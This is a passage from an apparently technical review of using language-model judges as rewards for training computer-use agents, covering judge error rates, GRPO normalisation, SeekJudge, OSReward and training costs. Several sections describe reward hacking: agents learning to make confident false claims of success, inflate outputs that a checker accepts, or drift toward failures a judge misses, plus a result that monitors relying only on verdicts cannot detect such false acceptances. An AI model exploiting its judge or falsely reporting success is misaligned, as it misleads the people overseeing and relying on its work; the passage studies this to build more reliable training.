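The recalls that Sun and colleagues measured in OSReward give GPT-4o a factor of 0.66 on the full set and 0.08 on the hard subset. The corresponding factors for Claude Opus 4.8 are 0.80 and 0.39.

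More attempts can make up for a weak signal, but the number needed rises quickly as the signal weakens. Suppose a small change in behaviour slightly improves an agent that succeeds on about 30% of attempts. Detecting that improvement from GPT-4o's verdicts as reliably as from a perfect judge's would take nearly three times as many training attempts at GPT-4o's full-set error rates, and roughly 100 times as many at its hard-set rates.

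In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the agent improves if the factor is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. As long as the factor is positive, random errors therefore change how fast the agent learns but not how well it eventually performs. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs while randomly flipping some verdicts. The language model solved 12.8% of problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with a factor of 0.7, 13.4% with a factor of zero and 0.2% with a factor of −0.1. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

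Agents trained with an error-prone judge might not catch up under common training settings. Many methods penalise the agent for moving far from its original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lower the final success rate, because they weaken the reward but not the penalty. In practice, training can also fail when the factor is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions. The factor was 0.4, which predicts only slower learning.

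### What dividing by the spread changes

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal but not its direction. El Mansouri and colleagues show that random errors then multiply the update by

(1 − a − b) × (standard deviation of true rewards / standard deviation of judged rewards)

In a large group where 30% of attempts succeed, GPT-4o's factor changes from 0.66 to 0.60 at its full-set error rates, and from 0.08 to 0.10 at its hard-set rates. The loss is greater when success is rare. If 5% of attempts succeed, 0.66 falls to 0.30. A perfect judge would accept only those few attempts, so they would stand out from the group. GPT-4o also accepts many failed attempts, which makes the accepted ones stand out less.

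The division also cancels the correction for success rates described earlier. A training method can apply that correction to each reward as (judged reward − a) / (1 − a − b), and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) does so with a method other than GRPO. In GRPO, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would give the same scores with or without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards and divide by that instead.

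### When errors depend on how the agent behaves

The derivation assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept a failed attempt no matter how the agent failed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors that break this assumption "systematic". An agent can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

Suppose an agent can either work carefully or do less work and confidently claim success. The judge accepts 95% of true successes either way, but confident claims make it accept more failures:

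| | Careful work | Confident claims |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 10% |
| Failures the judge accepts | 25% | 60% |
| Reward from successes | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Reward from failures | 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175 | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.540 |
| Expected reward | 0.460 | 0.635 |

Training favours confident claims, although they succeed a third as often as careful work. The judge is better than chance on both strategies, with a factor of 0.70 for careful work and 0.35 for confident claims. When the judge's errors depend on the agent's behaviour, a positive factor therefore doesn't ensure that the agent improves.

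Testing the judge before training could easily miss the problem. If the agent starts by working carefully on 90% of attempts, the judge rejects 71% of all failures and has a balanced accuracy of 83%. If training then moves the agent entirely to confident claims, the same judge rejects only 40% of failures.

As in the earlier comparison of two agents, correcting both strategies with one set of error rates widens the false lead, from 0.175 to 0.25 when the rates come from careful work. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that their fixed error rates may become inaccurate as the agent changes.

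Confident claims earn more here whenever the judge accepts more than 41% of their failures. Careful work would earn more instead if it succeeded on more than 55% of attempts, so a weak agent is more likely than a strong one to learn the wrong strategy.

The acceptance rates in this example are invented but plausible. In OSReward, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 20% of all failures and 56% to 58% of the hard ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of all failures and 30% of the hard ones. If careful work produced ordinary failures and confident claims produced only hard ones, Opus would give the two strategies almost the same average reward, about 0.35 and 0.36. Sun and colleagues' results don't show whether an agent could learn to produce hard failures that reliably.

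### Reward hacking

The agent's shift from careful work to confident claims in this example is reward hacking, in which an agent earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors while doing worse at the actual task. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot agent that collected high rewards from a vision-language judge without ever completing its assembly task.

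*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a condition for when training produces this result, known as reward hacking. More acceptances can bring more real successes, but a larger share of the accepted attempts may be failures. Reward hacking occurs when the loss from that larger share of failures exceeds the gain from the extra acceptances. In the example, acceptances rise from 46 to 63.5 per 100 attempts, which would add about 11 real successes if 62% of accepted attempts were still real successes. But that share falls to 15%, which removes about 30, for a net loss of about 19.

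False acceptances can reinforce themselves, because they influence training more as they become more common. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, true performance improved when 10% of the initially accepted responses were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong. Learning a useful skill can also lead to more false acceptances. An agent that learns to write clear final reports may help the judge recognise its successes, but may also make its failures more convincing.

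Rising rewards alone can't show whether a judge is accepting incorrect responses. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect these false acceptances from the training record if the judge's verdicts are the only information it has about correctness, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. The proof doesn't apply to a person who inspects the file an agent saved, since the file provides information beyond the judge's verdicts.

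They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The checker eventually accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When they revealed the true labels of a quarter of the accepted responses during training and used them to discourage the errors, 95.2% of the final responses were correct.

Systematic false positives don't always make an agent worse. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with it but still mostly reasoned correctly, and its accuracy levelled off below what a perfect checker achieved. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text, made up the code's output and ended up getting almost no answers right.

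The result depended mainly on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. The initial false-positive rate predicted the result poorly. Accepting answers that were slightly too high or too low stalled progress. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently over- or underestimate.

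### Which errors cost more

Gupta and Joshi report conflicting advice on whether to favour a judge with high precision or one with a high 1 − a − b. The better choice depends on how training uses the verdicts and what kind of errors the judge makes.

In reinforcement learning, false positives reinforce failed behaviour and false negatives discourage successful behaviour. False positives are usually more dangerous than false negatives when the agent can exploit them. An agent can often avoid a systematic false negative and still do the task. In an extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, a checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

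Random false positives can also do more harm than random false negatives. With the factor fixed at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' programming model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. Dividing by the standard deviation could explain part of this difference. When successes are rare, a judge that never accepts failures accepts few attempts, and each of those gets a high score. In their groups of eight attempts, the expected signal at the start of training was about 25% stronger with only false negatives than with only false positives. Once more than half the attempts succeed, the signal is stronger with only false positives, because real failures are then the rare cases that should stand out.

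The costs differ again when a team filters stored runs and trains an agent to imitate the accepted ones, a use that *CUARewardBench* also treats separately. For this use, as noted earlier, a false positive usually costs more than a false negative. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 have almost the same factor in OSReward, 0.66 and 0.65, but make opposite errors. With 1,000 attempts, 200 of them successful, they would keep:

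| Judge | Successes kept | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 194 | 248 |
| GPT-5.2 | 146 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, with a third more attempts | 194 | 83 |

The stricter judge is clearly better here unless extra attempts are very expensive. A lenient judge can also be made stricter. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics project, reduced false positives by accepting a run only when the judge model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

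Repeated filtering lets the agent adapt to the judge, but filtering once doesn't. Suppose an agent uses careful work and confident claims equally often, and each round of training makes it use them in the same proportions as the accepted runs. Confident claims would make up 58% of its attempts after one round and 96% after ten.

False negatives matter more when successes are scarce. If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success 56% of the time. GPT-5.2 accepted only 30% of the hard successes in OSReward. At that rate, it would accept a real success in just 22% of groups, leaving the agent few to learn from. Filtering with such a judge would also leave out many unusual but valid solutions, and they would remain underrepresented even if more attempts were collected.

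A strict judge also becomes less useful as the agent improves. If 900 of 1,000 attempts succeed, GPT-5.2 would wrongly reject 243 successes and wrongly accept 8 failures, at its full-set error rates. GPT-4o would wrongly reject 29 successes and wrongly accept 31 failures. GPT-4o's verdicts would be more useful, provided the agent didn't learn to produce the failures that GPT-4o accepts.

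## Training runs that use a judge's verdict as the reward

The simplest way to train on a judge's verdicts is to discard what the judge rejects and have the agent imitate the rest. Pan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a judge that rated each step instead of the whole run. They collected 737 runs of CogAgent, an agent trained mostly on websites and Android phones, on 80 iPhone tasks. They then trained it only on the steps the judge counted as progress. On 52 other iPhone tasks, its successes rose from 8 to 14. A similar experiment with a different agent on Android raised successes from 15 to 26 of 96 tasks, averaged over three training runs.

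Filtering steps by the judge's verdicts accounts for only part of these gains. Agents that imitated all of their own steps also improved, to 11 tasks on the iPhone and 18.9 on Android. Filtering therefore added three iPhone tasks, which could easily be chance, and about seven Android tasks, which is well beyond the variation between training runs. People agreed with 43 of the 50 step verdicts that Pan and colleagues sampled from the iPhone runs.

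Later projects filter whole runs on a much larger scale. *Weblica* (2026) describes a training set of 51,700 web runs, all accepted by GPT-4o. The judge agreed with people 88% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many failures it accepted. If half of the runs had succeeded before filtering and GPT-4o made errors at the same rates as in OSReward, about a quarter of the runs kept would be failures.

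### From filtering to reinforcement learning

In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained an Android phone agent with reinforcement learning, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The agent first learned from stored runs and then from fresh attempts, and its success rate rose from 17.7% to 67.2%. The judge's error against human labels was 2.8%, far lower than in most later studies, probably because phone runs are easier to judge.

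*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained web agents on tasks that had no checking scripts. After each phase of training, the system wrote new tasks based on the ones the agent had failed, so only a judge could score the next attempts. The judge, itself a trained language model, read the instruction, the list of actions and the text version of the final page. The reward was 1 if the judge gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", and 0 otherwise.

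On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 4.8% to 42.4%. The benchmark's own scripts produced these scores, rather than the judge that supplied the rewards. The gain comes from the whole method, though, which also replayed old attempts and penalised the agent for changing too much in one phase.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), WebRL's judge learned from runs by the agent it was judging. This should help because an agent starts to fail in new ways as it improves, and a judge trained only on older runs hasn't seen those failures. But someone or something other than the judge has to label the new runs, because a judge trained on its own labels would learn to repeat its mistakes.

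*ZeroGUI* (Hu et al., 2025) used no human labels. A vision-language model wrote the training tasks and judged the attempts. To reduce false acceptances, the system asked the judge several times and rewarded the agent only if every answer was "success". If the judge accepts a certain failed run on 70% of readings, for example, four readings would all accept it only 24% of the time. But a successful run with a 95% chance of acceptance on each reading would pass all four only 81% of the time. Requiring unanimity also doesn't help when the judge accepts a failed run on every reading.

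ZeroGUI trained its agents first on the generated tasks, then on the test tasks themselves, using the judge's verdicts as rewards in both stages. Aguvis-7B improved by 63% in relative terms and the stronger UI-TARS-7B-DPO by 14%. The results after the second stage don't show how well the agents would do on new tasks, though training on the test tasks is reasonable when the goal is to improve at a known set.

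By 2026 the usual method was to train a small model to imitate a stronger model's runs and then train it further with GRPO on live websites, as in *OpenWebRL* (2026). These projects generally compared the trained agent with its untrained version or with agents trained using other judges, which left open whether a judge's verdicts are as good a reward as a checking script's.

### How SeekJudge scores a run

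Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, made that comparison. Their judge is a nine-billion-parameter model that plays four roles:

1. **Condense** reads the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
2. **Ground** reads the screenshot before the action and names what the agent clicked, so "click 128, 453" becomes the name of a button.
3. **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline. If the timeline doesn't settle the matter, it picks a screenshot and asks a question about it, for up to eight rounds.
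4. **Analyze** answers that question from the one screenshot.

In the Google Pixel example, the timeline would show that the agent submitted an offer. Seek could then check whether the listing in the third screenshot is for a phone or a phone case.

No role reads more than two images at once. Wan and colleagues chose this design after testing Qwen3-VL-8B on 123 runs that a single screenshot could decide. When they added other screenshots from the same run to the decisive one, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, while its success recall rose slightly. Meaningless images of the same size caused no such decline. Extra screenshots can therefore make a judge more lenient even when it also has the decisive one, at least with this small model.

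The judge gives the run seven scores from 0 to 100, including how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence is for success and for failure. It also puts each step in one of nine classes. A small statistical model turns the seven scores into one trajectory score, and a fixed table gives each class a value. A step that completes part of the task earns +0.15, a detour −0.05, and a wrong action or a false claim of completion −0.15. The reward is

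trajectory score + 2 × average step value

A false claim at the end of an otherwise neutral ten-step run lowers the trajectory score by only 0.03. This can still matter when attempts at the same task have close scores, because GRPO compares them with each other. Graded scores also mean the agent can learn which of eight failed attempts came closest, whereas it would learn nothing if a yes-or-no verdict rejected all eight. However, GRPO also magnifies any random differences between the scores.

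### SeekJudge against OSWorld's scripts

Wan and colleagues trained two agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, in the presentation program Impress and in the operating system's settings. For each combination of agent and task area, they ran the training four times, each with a different source of reward: OSWorld's scripts, SeekJudge, CUAJudge or OS-Themis. The last two are earlier judges. CUAJudge reads many screenshots in one request, and OS-Themis divides the work among several model calls. They used OSWorld's scripts to measure success in every run.

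| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, test tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B, test tasks | Both, test tasks | Both, training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% | 51.4% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 41.6% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 43.9% |

SeekJudge's agents scored 3.3 points higher on test tasks than agents trained on the scripts' results, even though the same scripts graded the test. They scored higher in five of the six combinations of agent and application.

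The lead of SeekJudge's agents over the script-trained agents is promising but uncertain. Wan and colleagues estimated its standard error at 1.15 points from only three pairs of repeated runs, so the 95% interval is wide, from just below zero to about seven points. The test score is an average over five checkpoints, and SeekJudge's agents led at all five. However, the script-trained agents were still improving steadily when training stopped after 75 updates, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

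The scripts' large advantage on training tasks did not carry over to new ones. Each application had only 12 to 24 training tasks. If every update covered eight of them, the agents practised each task 25 to 50 times. Agents trained on the scripts may have learned what satisfied the scripts' particular checks.

Before training began, Wan and colleagues also fitted the statistical model behind SeekJudge's trajectory score to about 1,000 attempts that OSWorld's scripts had labelled. They did not adjust the other two judges this way. In one of the six settings, the researchers replaced this model with one fitted to other collections of runs. Test success fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still above the 30.4% of the agent trained on the scripts' results. SeekJudge probably doesn't need the scripts' labels, but the full comparison doesn't establish that.

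### Finding the wrong step

To test step verdicts, Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, which contains 278 runs across 177 applications. People labelled each run as a success or failure and each of the 5,634 steps as right or wrong, marking about 500 steps wrong. The researchers deliberately kept runs on which a version of SeekJudge built from larger models had been unsure. An independent expert agreed with only 80.9% of the final outcome labels.

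The table gives results for wrong steps. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
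| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

SeekJudge-9B found about 165 of the 500 wrong steps and raised more than 200 false alarms, which makes it far too unreliable to pinpoint an agent's mistakes. The questions about individual screenshots helped, since without them the larger version's F1 on steps fell from 45.7% to 38.7%.

When the average step value was included in the reward for the agent's whole run, test success in one setting rose from 33.6% to 38.8%, though a difference of that size between single training runs could be due to chance. When each step was rewarded with its own value, results ranged from ten percentage points worse to ten better across the six settings, with no overall gain. These results fit the fact that errors in step verdicts partly cancel in an average but have their full effect when each step has its own reward.

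### Training the judge itself

SeekJudge-9B learned by imitating larger models on 10,905 tasks. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd similarly but took more care over the labels. They collected more than 320,000 verdicts, varying both the judge and the screenshots it received, then applied the agreement filter described earlier. This left about 70,000 runs. Many appeared in two answer formats, so there were about 97,000 training examples.

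In the first stage, the small model learned to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts of a strong judge, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second stage was reinforcement learning, mostly on false successes. The model gave eight answers per run. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, a wrong verdict in the right format earned 0.1, and an answer in the wrong format earned 0.

Training made OS-Shepherd-9B much stricter on OSReward-Hard. It also doubled the difference between the expected rewards for a success and a failure, from 0.12 to 0.24, but the signal is still weak. About 60% of the hard runs that the trained judge accepts are failures, down from 67% before training.

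Sun and colleagues found that the second stage changed which errors the judge made but hardly improved its ability to tell successes from failures. Requiring a higher confidence before accepting a run might have had a similar effect with less compute. A model about four times larger, trained the same way, scored only 2.4 points higher in balanced accuracy on the hard runs and slightly lower on the full set.

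The labels also limit what OS-Shepherd can learn. The agreement filter lets through failed runs that every judge marks as successful, so the second stage could correct only the false successes that the strong judges had identified.

### What the verdicts cost

Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in the modest training run described earlier would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. A team that runs OS-Shepherd-9B on its own machines pays only for computing time.

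The saving over a cheap commercial model is much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $100 at the prices in the same study. It is more lenient than OS-Shepherd-9B, with a failure recall of 44.4% on the hard runs, but its balanced accuracy is higher on both the hard runs (65.2% against 61.9%) and the full set (88.2% against 86.3%). For a single training run, saving $32 is a weak reason to prefer OS-Shepherd-9B, though its stricter verdicts or open weights may be better reasons.

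Smaller experiments can also afford a stronger judge. If each update in Wan and colleagues' training used eight attempts at each of eight tasks, one run needed 4,800 verdicts, which would cost about $400 with Opus 4.8 as the judge.

Waiting for verdicts also takes time. SeekJudge can describe the early steps of a run while the agent is still working on later ones. In Wan and colleagues' tests, this cut the time per round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds.

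### Judged success and measured success in the same run

Most early reports of agents exploiting their judges came from settings where the agent did not work from screenshots of a computer. Agents training on Gaia2, a benchmark of simulated apps that agents operate through software commands, exploited an early version of its judge until the developers added another check. In the robot-assembly study mentioned earlier, the judged reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

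Wan and colleagues provide a direct test for computer use. While Qwen3-VL-8B was training, they recorded both the judge's verdict and the result of OSWorld's script for every attempt. The table shows changes over 75 updates, in percentage points, averaged over the three applications:

| Reward | Rise in judged success | Rise in success by the scripts | Judged minus script, at start | Judged minus script, at end |
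|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

When CUAJudge's verdict was the reward, the success rate according to CUAJudge rose six times as much as the success rate according to the scripts. The judge started out stricter than the scripts and ended up much more lenient. By the end, CUAJudge accepted and the scripts rejected at least 17.7% of all attempts.

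Judged success rose faster than true success with all three judges, which constant error rates can't explain. If a judge always accepted the same share of failures and rejected the same share of successes, judged success would rise more slowly than true success, as the earlier formula for measured rates implies. The agents must therefore have shifted towards behaviour that the judges scored more favourably than the scripts did, only slightly with OS-Themis and a great deal with CUAJudge.

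Some of that behaviour may have been legitimate, because scripts reject some valid solutions and the agent could have learned to produce more of them. Wan and colleagues had a person review 71 stored runs on which scripts and a strong judge, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, disagreed. The reviewer, who didn't know which verdict was which, sided with the judge on 48. But those runs came from a different collection, and the judge was more accurate than CUAJudge. A similar review of the late CUAJudge runs would be needed to show how much of the 25-point difference was exploitation. Script errors are unlikely to explain most of it, because the agent would have had to improve several times faster at valid solutions the scripts reject than at ones they accept.

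SeekJudge's smaller gap also calls for some caution, because its agent was trained to raise a graded score, while the table counts only whether each run passed. An agent could learn to inflate the scores of failed runs without pushing them over the pass threshold.

### Whether the most accurate judge trains the best agent

In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the judge with the highest F1 on stored runs did train the best agents. The other measures are less reassuring:

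| Judge | Precision on CUAStepBench | Success recall | F1 | Failures accepted | Test success of trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2% | about 41% | 29.8% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% | about 18% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3% | 51.5% | 59.8% | about 23% | 24.1% |

The shares of failures accepted are calculated from the published rates, which imply that about 52% of the runs were successes.

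CUAJudge accepted less than half as many of the failures as SeekJudge did, yet its verdicts diverged furthest from the scripts during training. The same is broadly true of CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepted about 26% of the failures. A team that chose its judge for high precision on stored runs, as the usual advice for filtering suggests, would have picked CUAJudge. That precision measures how often a judge accepts the failures agents already produce, but not how easily an agent can learn to produce failures the judge misses.

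The form of the reward also differed between the judges, so the results don't isolate the quality of their verdicts. In one setting, Wan and colleagues reduced SeekJudge's reward to a plain yes or no. With that reward, the agent's test success was 35.9%, compared with 33.5% for CUAJudge, a difference well within the variation between runs. Much of SeekJudge's lead in that setting may therefore come from its step values rather than from more accurate verdicts on the outcome.

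The most accurate judge on CUAStepBench was Codex with GPT-5.5, with an F1 of 77.9%. It cost about 100 times as much as SeekJudge, and the researchers did not train an agent on its verdicts. Sun and colleagues evaluated OS-Shepherd only on stored runs, where it did well for its price, so it is unknown how well it would resist exploitation by an agent trained on its verdicts. A short training run with independently checked results is a better basis for choosing a reward judge than a few extra points of benchmark accuracy.

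### When the same judge gives the final score

The danger is greatest when the same judge supplies the rewards and measures the result. If Wan and colleagues had let each judge score its own agent, the measured gains would have been 30 points for CUAJudge, 14 for SeekJudge and 8 for OS-Themis. CUAJudge would have looked like the best source of rewards, even though its agent gained only about half as much as SeekJudge's when the scripts scored them.

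Correcting the score for the judge's known error rates wouldn't make it reliable, because those rates change during training. The 88% agreement with people reported for *Weblica*'s judge also doesn't guarantee that the judge will remain accurate. *Weblica* uses GPT-4o first to select the runs that the agent imitates and then to reward the agent's new attempts. If GPT-4o tends to miss a certain kind of failure, the agent can learn to produce it in the first stage and be rewarded for it in the second.

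Scoring the agent with a different judge reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Wan and colleagues note that *PRO-CUA*, another 2026 project, outperformed a rule-based reward on web tasks, but a GPT-5 judge measured success. The rule-based reward also scored the agent on matching reference actions, which is a poor substitute for checking the outcome.

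When scripts can check some of the tasks, a team can train on tasks scored by the judge and test on tasks scored by scripts, as Qi and colleagues did. On live websites, people have to check a sample of the runs the judge accepted. Suppose they label 100 accepted runs from the start of training and 100 from the end, and the share of real successes falls from 75% to 50%. The 95% margin of error on that 25-point fall would be about 13 points, small enough to show that the judge had become less reliable. At OSReward's rate of 47 minutes per run, labeling all 200 runs would take about 157 hours.
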